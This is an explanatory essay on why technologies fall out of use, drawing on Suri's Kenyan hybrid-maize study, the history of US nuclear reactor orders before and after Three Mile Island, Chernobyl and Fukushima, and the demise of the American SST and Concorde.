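In Kenyan field trials, hybrid seed and fertilizer increased maize yields and profits by 40% to 100%, and both had been on sale since the 1960s. Yet many farmers didn't use them, and others kept starting and stopping. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2009) followed about 1,200 households from 1997 to 2004. Total use of hybrid maize barely changed, but 30% of households switched into or out of it over three survey years, and 39% did over four.

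Suri's explanation is that farmers differ in how much they gain from hybrid seed and how much it costs them to get it. For example, a farmer who gains 10 bags of maize from hybrid seed buys it when the seed, fertilizer and trip to the shop cost the equivalent of 9. If the nearest shop runs out the next year and a longer trip raises the cost to 11, the farmer goes back to local seed. A neighbour who gains 20 bags buys hybrid seed in both years. A third farmer would gain 30 bags but never buys it, because the nearest supplier is so far away that the cost is 35.

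To estimate the gains, Suri used a yield equation that can be simplified to

y = τ + θ + (β + φθ)h

Here y is the logarithm of a farmer's yield, and h is 1 in a year with hybrid seed and 0 otherwise. The term τ is the farmer's general skill and land quality, which help equally with either seed. The term θ is a trait that affects yields and also changes the yield gain from hybrid seed, β is the average gain, and φ measures how strongly the gain depends on θ. The full equation also includes rainfall, labour, fertilizer and other inputs. Households that switch have yields with both kinds of seed, and comparing households with different histories of use makes it possible to estimate β and φ.

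The estimate of φ was negative, so farmers with higher average yields gained less from hybrid seed. The average gain was about 60%, before the cost of reaching a supplier. Households that used hybrid seed throughout gained substantially, while those that switched in and out of it gained close to nothing. A small group that never used it would have gained the most, an estimated 150% or so, but they lived further from fertilizer sellers and roads. The seed price was the same across the country, so suppliers couldn't charge more in remote areas and had little reason to go there.

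This also explains why simpler methods gave contradictory answers. Comparing users with non-users suggested that hybrid seed raised yields by 50% to 100%. Comparing the same household's yields with and without it suggested almost no effect, because only households that switched into or out of hybrid seed can be compared this way. Someone who studied only the farmers who had quit might have wrongly concluded that the seed was useless to everyone because it was of little use to them.

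The result for switchers is more secure than the 150% for households that never used hybrid seed. Suri had no hybrid yields from those households during the study, so their figure is a model estimate. The findings also hold mainly when two of the 22 districts are left out, both of which had very high adult mortality.

### Failure to persist or sensible experimentation?

A high quitting rate is compatible with two explanations. Researchers and officials often treat quitting as a failure, believing that farmers would benefit from carrying on but run out of money, lack advice or give up before the benefits arrive. Iowa State University's researchers recommend longer support for this reason. The other explanation is that farmers try a practice, find that it doesn't pay on their land and sensibly drop it.

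The timing of quitting can help to separate them. If farmers are experimenting, most who quit should do so in the first few seasons and stay away unless something changes. Hassen found that Ethiopian farmers with more years of experience were indeed less likely to give up fertilizer and improved seed. But the same pattern would appear if farmers got better with practice and early quitters had stopped too soon. Telling the two apart requires data on what each farmer gained and how long they continued.

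Suri's switchers don't fit either explanation very well. About 90% of the households had used hybrid maize at some point, having first tried it an average of 19 years earlier, and only about 0.3% of those growing traditional varieties said they were experimenting. Credit didn't seem to be the main obstacle either. In 2004, 41% of households applied for credit and 83% of those received it, with no significant difference between switchers and others. However, households that expected a refusal may not have applied. The switchers seem to have known the seed well and to have bought it when it was worth the trouble.

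There is also good evidence that some farmers don't use inputs that would be profitable. Suri describes experiments in western Kenya by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, who estimated that fertilizer gave an average annual return of about 70%. When the researchers let farmers commit to buying fertilizer right after the harvest, when the farmers had cash, use rose by 17%, about as much as if the price had been halved at planting time. Farmers who would have gained from fertilizer but had spent their money by planting season went without it because they lacked cash, not because they had concluded that it didn't work.

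Whether quitting is a mistake also depends on who benefits from the practice. Several of the studies that Plastina and colleagues cite found that US farmers lose money on cover crops because of seed costs and smaller harvests. These farmers have good reason to stop, even though the public loses cleaner water and healthier soil. The loss can be quick, because one ploughing can release carbon that the soil took years of no-till to store. Longer payments might be worthwhile in such cases, to pay for the public benefit rather than to teach farmers that the practice is good for them.

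An experiment could test the case for longer support. Researchers would randomly assign farmers to one or five years of payments, then track yields, costs and use of the practice for several years after the last payment. If more of the five-year group kept using the practice profitably after payments ended, the one-year farmers had stopped too early. If both groups dropped it as soon as payments ended, it had probably not been worth its cost to them.

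## Did reactor accidents end nuclear orders, or had the decline already begun?

Orders for new nuclear reactors in the United States collapsed in the 1970s. Most of the collapse came before 1979, when the country had its worst accident at a commercial reactor, though people often blame the accident for it. The number of working reactors can keep rising long after electricity companies lose interest in ordering more, because a reactor may take ten years to open and then run for forty.

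### Separating a trigger from an underlying decline

A trigger is a visible event, such as an accident, after which people restrict or drop a technology. An underlying decline is a fall in orders, use or profitability that began before the trigger. Suppose a ferry line starts losing passengers when a bridge opens nearby. Five years later one of its boats runs aground, and the company closes the line. The grounding is the trigger and the loss of passengers is the underlying decline, so the line might have closed even without the accident.

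The trend before an accident shows how much of the decline the accident didn't cause. If a line's daily passengers had already fallen from 1,000 to 200 before an accident grounded it, the grounding can't explain that loss. But the trend doesn't show what would have happened without the accident. Passenger numbers might have levelled off at 200, and the line might have survived.

It also helps to look at other ferries that compete with bridges but had no accident. If they closed at about the same time, the grounding probably made little difference. But if news of the grounding also frightened their passengers, the comparison hides part of the accident's effect. Nuclear power has the same problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that reactor accidents strengthened anti-nuclear movements in countries where they had not happened, such as Germany and Switzerland. The other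 ferries may also differ from this one in ways that matter.

Investigators can add up the costs that followed the accident, such as repairs, higher insurance premiums and compliance with new safety rules. They can't easily tell which of these the company would have faced anyway, because regulators may already have been tightening the rules. A cost changes the outcome only if the line would have been worth running without it.

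The company's own explanation is useful because managers know things that outsiders don't. But they may prefer blaming regulators or bad luck to blaming their own forecasts, and they often give several reasons without saying how much each mattered.

All this evidence bears on whether the line would have closed without the grounding, and when. If it would have closed two years later anyway, the accident only brought the closure forward. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every estimate depends on assumptions about how the ferry would have competed with the bridge.

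### US orders before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a water pump stopped at one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then failed to close, and the control panel did not show the operators that cooling water was escaping. About half the core melted. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that people within 16 km received about 0.08 millisieverts of radiation, compared with about 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources, and that no study had found any effect on health.

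The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) gives the number of reactors that US utilities ordered and cancelled each year. It counts a cancellation only if the utility had ordered the reactor's steam supply system, which committed the utility to paying at least a penalty.

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled | All orders to date, minus cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 162 |
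| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 203 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 224 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 215 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 217 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 211 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 199 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 191 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 175 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 169 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 151 |

US reactor orders were declining before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975. From 1975 to 1978, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 38, so the total on order was shrinking. Utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, 52 of them before 1979.

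Utilities went on cancelling reactors after 1982, and counting those cancellations lowers the share that came before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, put that share at 40% of all US cancellations between 1960 and 2010. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?*, report that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, 41 in all by the Energy Information Administration's count. This is weaker evidence of an underlying decline than it sounds, because it doesn't show when the utilities cancelled them. If a utility ordered a reactor in 1974 and cancelled it in 1982, either the accident or earlier troubles could have been the cause.

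These cancellations were not discontinuance, because American utilities kept running most of the reactors they had. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that nuclear power supplied about 12% of US electricity a year after the accident. By 2023, its share was about 18%. Utilities stopped ordering new reactors in the 1970s.

### Why did utilities stop ordering?

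For its study, the Energy Information Administration looked for the reasons for all 100 cancellations. It used regulators' written decisions for the larger cases that had already reached a ruling and asked the utilities about the rest, allowing them to give more than one reason.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
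| Another source of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

In 1972, the electricity industry's nine regional councils expected peak demand to grow by between 7.7% and 9.9% a year. The 1973 oil embargo then pushed up the price of electricity and slowed the economy, and by 1978 the councils expected growth of between 3.3% and 6.0%. Demand doubles in nine years at 8% annual growth, but takes almost sixteen at 4.5%. Utilities that had planned for the faster growth had too many power stations. They normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman calculate that they had 35% more in 1975 and at least 30% more in most years until 1984.

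Utilities were also running short of money. In 1965, 89% of a sample of utilities had a bond rating above Baa, the level at which many institutions refused to lend. By 1975, only 50% did. Utility shares by then sold for less than their book value, so issuing new ones hurt existing shareholders. Managers could protect shareholders by building less, and nuclear plants were tempting to cut because they cost 30% to 100% more to build than coal plants and their final cost was harder to predict.

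Longer construction made demand harder to forecast and borrowing more expensive. *Time* reported that the average time needed to build a nuclear plant had grown from about seven years in 1970 to twelve in 1980. A utility therefore had to forecast demand twelve years ahead and pay interest throughout. At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of construction becomes a debt of $1.95 after seven years and $3.14 after twelve.

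Regulation was one reason for the delays, and it was expanding well before the accident. Requirements grew quickly after 1971 as larger reactors entered service and operators discovered safety problems. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until the waste problem was resolved. No utility gave regulation as its only reason for cancelling a reactor, but new rules could delay a plant past the date when customers needed it, or make coal the cheaper option.

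Utilities gave most of their reasons for cancellations at a fairly steady rate from 1972 to 1982, though in later years they more often said that another source of power had become cheaper. If Three Mile Island had become the main cause, we would expect them to have blamed regulation much more often after 1979.

Still, the researchers warned that counting reasons measures their importance only imprecisely. A utility that blamed a lack of money may have lacked it partly because the accident had frightened lenders. Some utilities may also have found it easier to blame regulators than to admit they had ordered too many reactors.

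Utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units over the same eleven years, although those plants faced the same slump in demand. This suggests that nuclear power had problems of its own. But the difference existed before 1979, and reactors' higher costs and longer construction times could explain it without an accident. The comparison is also rough because the study doesn't give the number of fossil-fuel units utilities had ordered.

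### Did the accident prevent a recovery?

The evidence that the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power is stronger for reactors already under construction than for new orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, issued no operating licences for ten months after the accident. It then required approved evacuation plans before it would license a plant, and follow-up studies led to new standards that delayed construction again. Koomey and Hultman found that the fastest projects begun between 1966 and 1972 took around five years, but the fastest begun in 1973 and 1974 took much longer. They suggest that these later plants were just far enough along in 1979 for new rules to force expensive changes. They accept that the accident delayed some plants and raised their costs, but note that some tightening of the rules was justified and that costs also rose in France,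 Germany and Britain without a comparable accident.

Utilities also began to abandon reactors at a later stage. They had not started building any of the 52 reactors they cancelled before 1979, but they had started on 18 of the 48 they cancelled over the next four years. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) use a slightly different definition in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* and count three cancellations during construction before the accident and 32 between 1980 and 1984. The accident may well have contributed, but a utility short of money would first cancel the reactors it had not started building. Once those were gone, it could only cancel reactors already under construction.

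Poberejsky and Gex go further and estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today if the accident had not happened. They use a method called synthetic control, which builds an imaginary United States out of other countries:

Ŷ(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + w₃Y₃(t) + …

Here Y₁(t), Y₂(t) and so on are the changes in other countries' reactor numbers in year t, and the w's are weights. The researchers choose the weights so that the combination Ŷ(t) resembles the United States as closely as possible before 1979. They attribute any later gap between the real country and the imaginary one to the accident.

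| Year | Actual US reactors | Estimate without the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

The method can work well when the other countries faced the same conditions apart from the accident. Poberejsky and Gex name France, Japan and the Soviet Union as the best examples of countries that carried on with reactors. They left out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because those countries also cut back. That was correct if Three Mile Island caused the cutbacks. If slow demand and high interest rates caused them, the exclusion removes the countries that most resembled the United States and makes the accident's effect look larger. The Soviet Union is an especially poor match because it had its own oil and gas and set its own energy prices. Csereklyei notes that energy demand did not fall there after the oil crises,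 as it did elsewhere.

Counting reactors instead of orders can also hide when a decline began. If a country orders ten reactors a year until 1973 and none afterwards, and each takes ten years to complete, its number of working reactors keeps rising until 1983. A researcher who looks only at working reactors will see growth before a 1979 accident and stagnation soon after it, even though the last order came six years before the accident. The count in the table seems to include reactors under construction, since the United States had only 72 licensed to operate in early 1980. Including them shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, because utilities place an order before they start to build.

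Poberejsky and Gex argue that weak demand can't have been the problem, because the United States had 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident and went on to finish 52 of them. But utilities ordered only 13 reactors between 1975 and 1978, so at least 81 of the 94 had been ordered by 1974 and reflect utilities' confidence before the slump. The estimate of 200 is better read as the gap between the United States and countries that kept building, whatever caused it.

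The accident could still have mattered later by preventing a recovery in orders. US electricity demand kept growing by around 3% a year into the early 1990s. If utilities had built nothing, growth at that rate would have cut a 35% surplus of capacity to about 16% in five years. They were still finishing power stations, so the surplus lasted longer, but they would eventually have needed new ones. By then they had good reason to avoid nuclear power, because another company had lost a year-old reactor and faced a clean-up bill of about $1 billion. A Harris poll a year after the accident found that most Americans still favoured nuclear power, but a similar majority opposed a plant in their own community.

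Other changes made a recovery unlikely. US interest rates peaked at about 20% around 1980. A 1978 law opened electricity generation to independent companies. Koomey and Hultman cite the former regulator Peter Bradford's argument that this left investors, rather than utilities' customers, to pay if a plant ran over budget. They conclude that such factors did more than the accident at Three Mile Island to prevent new orders. That seems right for the first half of the 1980s, when utilities had more capacity than they needed. The evidence is much thinner for later years, because Chernobyl in 1986 makes it impossible to see how long the effects of Three Mile Island alone would have lasted.

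### What changed after Chernobyl?

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test. Explosions destroyed the reactor, and the fire that followed spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Three Mile Island accident had not contaminated other countries.

Chernobyl also seems to have affected reactor construction more widely. Csereklyei measured the capacity of the reactors that 31 countries started building each year from 1965 to 2009. After allowing for energy use and other factors, she found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide and Three Mile Island did not. In some regions, Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years.

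Construction starts are a better measure than working reactors because they respond sooner to an accident. But Csereklyei's data omit nearly all the American plants that utilities abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island, which could distort the estimate for that accident. She also reports that a 2012 study by Fuhrmann, using a different statistical method, found that both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced construction. Worldwide construction starts had been falling since 1977, nine years before Chernobyl, which deepened the decline.

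Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied working reactors in 34 countries. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy in their data added about one reactor a year. Afterwards it added fewer than one every two years, and later almost none. The fall was much smaller in non-democracies. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants.

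That number matches the most basic version of their analysis, in which each country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl (0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years = 389). When the researchers allowed for national income, the yearly fall was 0.683, which would give 882 missing reactors. The total is not a reliable measure of what Chernobyl caused, because this one change to the analysis more than doubles it.

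The researchers also found a fall when they gave each country its own steady trend, but a steady trend can't describe American orders, which surged and then collapsed. They point out that the number of US reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island and stopped rising only after Chernobyl, and Marginal Revolution concludes that Chernobyl ended construction in the United States. But utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so all the US reactors that opened in the 1980s had been ordered by the end of that year. By 1986 those orders were running out. Poberejsky and Gex blame Three Mile Island for much the same missing reactors, and the two accidents can't each have caused the whole loss.

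Makarin and colleagues offer better evidence on how an accident can help a technology's opponents. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became less likely to vote for nuclear power, though the two had not been linked before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it. Coal and oil interests had opposed nuclear power for decades, but the accident seems to have made their lobbying more effective.

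After Chernobyl, Italy held a referendum in 1987 and shut all four of its nuclear plants. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) shows that its plans for new ones were already in trouble. Many towns had refused to host them, and only one of the four power stations on order had a realistic chance of completion. The earlier decline therefore explains much of Italy's failure to build new plants, but it gave up its working plants because of the vote.

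Finland halted its plans for new reactors but was building one again by 2005. Sweden decided to phase out nuclear power after a referendum that, according to research by Nohrstedt cited by Csereklyei, would not have been held without the Three Mile Island accident. The government then allowed new reactors to open, and it did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl. About two-thirds of Sweden's plants were still running at the end of 2010, the original deadline. Belgium decided on a phase-out in 2003, seventeen years after Chernobyl, so a country can turn against nuclear power without a new accident.

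### Why did Germany and Japan react differently to Fukushima?

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Many countries were planning new reactors at the time, whereas a slump in orders had preceded the Three Mile Island accident.

Germany looks like the clearest case of an accident ending a technology. According to Poberejsky and Gex, the government cancelled extensions to its reactors' lives within three days, and within three months committed to closing them all by 2022. It disconnected about 8 of its 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity almost at once. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

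Germany had decided to phase out nuclear power in 2000 and wrote the plan into law well before Fukushima. A later government kept the phase-out but gave the reactors more time shortly before the accident. Fukushima therefore brought closures forward and made it politically difficult to delay them again. Measuring its effect would mean comparing the actual closing dates with those under the extension, not with a Germany that kept its reactors indefinitely. That comparison assumes that no later government would have changed the dates again, although one already had. Csereklyei adds that it is debatable how far strategy, rather than approaching elections, drove the decision.

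Japan had no plan to phase out nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. Its 54 reactors produced around 30% of its electricity, and within about a year of the accident it had suspended all of them for inspection. The trend, the timing and the stated reason all point to the accident as the cause. The government closed even plants that had survived the same disaster, including Onagawa, which was nearer the centre of the earthquake and had shut down safely behind a higher sea wall.

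Japan suspended its reactors after the accident but had 12 back in operation by February 2024. Another country brought forward the permanent closure of its reactors, while Csereklyei saw little immediate change of policy in the United States or China.

### How much of the decline did accidents cause?

In the United States, about nine-tenths of the fall in new reactor orders came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered an average of 36 reactors a year from 1972 to 1974 and 3 a year from 1975 to 1978, then stopped altogether. If orders would otherwise have continued at 3 a year, the accident accounts for the last tenth. Even then, it may not have prevented many reactors from being completed, since utilities completed none of the 13 they ordered between 1975 and 1978. The accident could have prevented 200 reactors by 2020 only if utilities would otherwise have recovered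 from the slump and completed about five a year for four decades.

The accident could have affected cancellations more than orders. Since 40% of cancellations came before it, it caused at most 60%, and that many only if utilities would otherwise have cancelled no more reactors. Utilities cancelled 9 reactors a year from 1974 to 1978 and 12 a year from 1979 to 1982. If the earlier rate had continued, they would have cancelled 36 reactors in the second period instead of 48. By this estimate, the accident caused 12 cancellations, a quarter of those in the second period. The true number could be lower, because interest rates were also rising, or higher, because utilities had already cancelled many of their weakest projects.

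Chernobyl probably explains a substantial part of the fall in construction starts outside the United States, but existing estimates don't separate its effect well from the decline that began in 1977, so nobody can give a comparable percentage for the worldwide slowdown. The case that accidents were responsible is strongest where governments shut working reactors soon afterwards, as in Italy and Japan. Fukushima led Germany to close its reactors years earlier than it otherwise would have, but didn't cause the original decision to close them.

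## Why did supersonic airliners disappear?

In the early 1960s, many people in aviation expected supersonic airliners, which fly faster than sound, to replace ordinary jets, much as jets were replacing propeller aircraft. Apart from the Soviet Tu-144, there were two main programmes. The US Congress stopped funding the American supersonic transport, or SST, in 1971, before one had flown. Concorde, which Britain and France built together, carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, when its two airlines retired it about three years after a fatal crash. An accident may have triggered Concorde's withdrawal from use, but not the SST's cancellation.

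### Eight sonic booms a day

President Kennedy announced the American programme in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am took options on six Concordes. He warned Congress that engineers might not solve the technical problems, that the aircraft might not make money, and that the public might not tolerate sonic booms. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people below hear as a bang. The shock wave sweeps a strip of ground up to 50 miles wide for the whole supersonic part of the flight (Heppenheimer, *The Space Shuttle Decision*, 1999).

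To find out how people would react to sonic booms, the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) and the air force produced 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City between February and July 1964, usually eight a day. Researchers interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times, and *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports the results. The table gives the strength of the booms in pounds per square foot of extra air pressure.

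| Period in 1964 | Average boom | Seriously annoyed | Could live with eight a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February–19 April | 1.13 | 37% | Over 90% |
| 20 April–14 June | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| 15 June–25 July | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

The share of people who couldn't accept the booms roughly doubled from the first period to the second, although the booms were only 9% stronger. Borsky thought annoyance grew mainly because the booms became stronger, but residents may also have been losing patience.

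The test was fairly gentle. Nearly a third of residents had personal or family ties to aviation, the booms came only in daytime, and people knew they would stop after a few months. Even so, Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014) reports 655 complaints in the first week. Almost 5,000 people eventually claimed for damage, mostly cracked plaster. Instruments in the FAA's test houses detected no significant damage, but more than 40% of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes.

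Attitudes to the programme made a large difference to whether residents accepted the booms. Of those who thought that the SST was essential, that local booms were necessary and that the booms did no damage, 92% could still accept them at the end, compared with 57% of those who believed none of these things.

### A heavier aircraft for a smaller market

The booms were a commercial problem as well as a nuisance. After further tests in 1966 with larger aircraft, officials concluded that the SST could never fly at supersonic speed over land. Boeing, which won the contract to build it, thought it could sell as many as 1,200 without restrictions but only 500 if they were limited to ocean routes. At $40 million each, that meant $28 billion in lost sales.

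The programme's manager expected the government to recover its money once Boeing had sold 300. HistoryNet reports that 26 airlines had orders for 122.

The aircraft also kept getting heavier. Boeing had won with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but it dropped the swinging wings in 1968 because their machinery weighed too much. According to a case history, *The Supersonic Transport*, the planned weight rose from 350,000 pounds in Kennedy's proposal to 750,000. The expected boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration, more than twice the strongest average in Oklahoma City.

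A weak business case was not enough to stop the programme. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy's proposal used, had found no economic justification for it. Two reviews that President Nixon commissioned in 1969 were also unfavourable, and one recommended ending government support. Nixon continued anyway because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport, and Congress approved the money by a large margin.

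### The campaign and the votes of 1971

William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from home in his spare time. It had only about 4,000 members, but newspapers widely reprinted his maps of the areas where people would hear regular booms. In 1970 the Sierra Club and other national groups joined a larger coalition against the SST. More than a dozen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements opposing the plane.

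The campaign also gained new arguments. At a congressional hearing in May 1970, the physicist Richard Garwin testified that one SST would make as much noise at take-off as 50 jumbo jets. Russell Train, a White House environmental adviser, warned that water vapour from a fleet of 500 could destroy some of the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Another scientist later told Congress that the loss of ozone could cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Within months, new research showed that the water vapour would have almost no effect on ozone, although nitrogen oxides in the exhaust then became a greater concern.

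The House of Representatives narrowly approved funding in May 1970, but the Senate rejected it in December by 52 votes to 41. A compromise kept the programme going until the end of March 1971. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reports that the House voted 215–204 on 18 March to end funding. Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* records that the Senate refused by 51–46 to restore the money six days later. The government had spent $864 million.

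In May the House reversed itself and voted to spend the roughly $85 million set aside for closing the programme on continuing it, and Nixon urged the Senate to follow. The Senate refused by 58–37, a much wider margin than in March. A revival would have been difficult in any case. The Boeing executive in charge had said in March, "We are out of the S.S.T.", according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. Boeing could legally have continued with private money, but it was already close to bankruptcy after developing the 747.

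### Did Congress object to the cost or the environmental harm?

For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) sent questionnaires to 395 current and former members of Congress three years after the votes and got 134 replies, 114 of them informative enough to use.

Most of those who had always opposed the SST gave the environment as a main reason. But those who had switched from support to opposition mostly said it cost too much or that other things needed the money more. Several of them still hoped someone would build a supersonic airliner. Senator Lee Metcalf, for example, thought research could solve the environmental problems but feared the aircraft would never pay for itself. Yet when Bell asked what had defeated the programme, even many of its supporters credited the environmental campaign. Bell concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case would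 have defeated the programme alone.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about 19 of the 51 members who had switched from support to opposition gave usable answers. They were writing just after the 1973 oil crisis, which may have led them to remember cost as more important than it had seemed at the time. The votes were also so close that six representatives or three senators changing sides would have reversed them, so any of several influences could have been decisive. One may have been a new House rule that put members' names on record, at a time when more than 85% of the public opposed the SST in polls.

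The campaign may also have influenced members who gave other reasons for their votes. Senator Clinton Anderson had previously voted for the aircraft and was close to one of its leading supporters. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that he voted against it in March 1971 and explained that his mail had run heavily against it. Another senator who received similar letters might instead have told Bell that the country had better uses for the money.

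Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that sonic booms were the key to the SST's defeat, while the case history concludes that Congress withdrew support mainly because it had other priorities. Both can be right, because public dislike of the booms closed the overland routes, which made the aircraft a worse investment.

The timing suggests that the campaign mattered a lot. Officials had known about the poor economics for years, but Congress had kept paying. Between the easy vote of 1969 and the defeat of 1971, organised opposition grew into a national movement. However, the economy also went into recession and the Vietnam War was straining the budget, so the campaign doesn't fully explain the defeat.

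### Why were there so few Concordes?

Concorde survived its own political troubles partly because a 1962 treaty committed Britain and France to share the costs. Sixteen airlines once held options on 74 aircraft, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet*. Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in 1973 because they doubted they could sell enough tickets at the fares needed for a 100-seat aircraft that burned so much fuel. Bell's figures imply that a full Concorde would use about six times as much fuel per passenger as a full 747. Later reports of its hourly fuel use suggest a ratio nearer four, still a severe handicap.

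The United States also banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country or its territorial waters without special permission, under a rule that took effect on 27 April 1973. Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) notes that the rule left supporters of supersonic flight to prove that their aircraft were environmentally acceptable. The rule came two years after Congress cancelled the American SST, so it can't have caused that cancellation, but it restricted Concorde's supersonic flight to routes over water. It was still in force when the FAA (2026) proposed replacing it.

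Only British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned, bought Concordes. Fourteen entered service, seven with each airline. British Airways' first route, opened in January 1976, was from London to Bahrain. By 2003 both airlines flew them mainly to New York, and British Airways also flew to Barbados in season. Concorde took about three and a half hours from London to New York, less than half the time of an ordinary jet.

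### From the crash to retirement

In July 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a piece of metal that had fallen from another aircraft. The metal shredded a tyre, and the fragments led to an engine fire. The Concorde crashed soon afterwards, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. *End of an era* (Woodman, 2003) calls Concorde's safety record before the crash exemplary.

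The crash grounded the fleet but did not lead to its immediate retirement. Engineers fitted stronger tyres, bulletproof linings for the fuel tanks and better-protected wiring. British Airways also spent £14 million on new interiors, which suggests it did not expect to stop flying the aircraft soon. Passenger flights resumed in November 2001.

By then the September 11 attacks had badly hurt transatlantic travel. British Airways had flown Concorde to New York and back twice a day before the crash, but it restarted with one daily return flight and never found enough passengers for a second. Business executives made up 70% of its Concorde customers, and many of their companies had cut back. Rod Eddington, then head of the airline, later told Creedy (2018), in *Concorde decision was the right one, says former BA boss*, that use by major corporate customers had fallen by 80%.

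On 10 April 2003 Air France and British Airways announced that they would retire Concorde. FlightGlobal reported their reasons. Air France's maintenance costs had risen by 72%. Airbus, the successor to Concorde's original manufacturers, expected maintenance over the next few years to cost £40 million more than the airlines had projected. Air France had been filling only about half its Concorde seats, and this fell to 20% after the Iraq war began in March. Air France stopped flying Concorde at the end of May, and British Airways stopped in October.

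The costs and the empty seats made each other worse, as a rough calculation shows. *The Times*, in an article reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *Concorde Retirement 2003*, reported that British Airways would have to spend the £40 million over two to five years, or £8–20 million a year. One return flight a day with 50 passengers each way carries 36,500 people a year, so the extra cost would be £220–550 per passenger per flight. British Airways was selling discounted return tickets for £3,999, so it might have covered that. But one flight on the day of the announcement carried only 20 passengers, and at that level the extra cost would be £550–1,370 each.

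### Twelve aircraft and one manufacturer

By 2003, British Airways had seven Concordes and Air France five. Such a small fleet makes every change expensive, because someone has to design and test each new part however few aircraft need it. If that work costs F, each finished part costs v, and there are n aircraft, the cost per aircraft is

F/n + v

Equipment costs more per aircraft in a small fleet because the development cost is spread over fewer aircraft. If a new cockpit door costs $3 million to develop and $25,000 to make, the total cost per aircraft is $28,000 for a fleet of 1,000 and $275,000 for a fleet of 12. These development and production costs are made up, but the result is realistic. After September 2001, airlines had to fit stronger cockpit doors, and FlightGlobal reported a price of $300,000 for a Concorde and as little as $25,000 for a Boeing.

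Each airline also depended on the other to share development costs. If Air France retired its five aircraft, British Airways would have to spread those costs over its seven, and the door in the example would cost about $454,000 per aircraft. Air France had less reason to continue because its Concordes had never made as much money as British Airways'.

Both airlines depended on Airbus, which made the parts, gave technical advice and held the certificate that allowed Concorde to fly. Three weeks after the announcement, the British Airways chairman, Lord Marshall, told *The Times* that Airbus had refused to support the aircraft beyond October. He said Airbus wanted to move its Concorde staff to more profitable work, and that British Airways might have continued if the French had shared the extra costs.

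Marshall's account differs from his airline's original statement, which cited falling revenue and rising costs. He also had a motive to blame the French for a decision that was unpopular in Britain. British Airways had shelved the safety modifications to two of its seven Concordes before the announcement, so it was already cutting back by its own choice. Eddington still defended the decision in 2018. Probably both airlines had weak reasons to continue, and Airbus's refusal meant they could not wait for business to recover.

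Richard Branson, the chairman of Virgin Atlantic, wanted to keep Concorde flying and offered to take over British Airways' aircraft for £1 if the figures looked workable. But a new owner would still have needed Airbus's support, and Heritage Concorde reports that Airbus was unwilling to transfer the certificate to another company. Jock Lowe, a former Concorde chief pilot, argued that British Airways should have used the 1962 treaty to force the French side to continue its support, but the airline didn't try.

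### Would Concorde have lasted without the crash?

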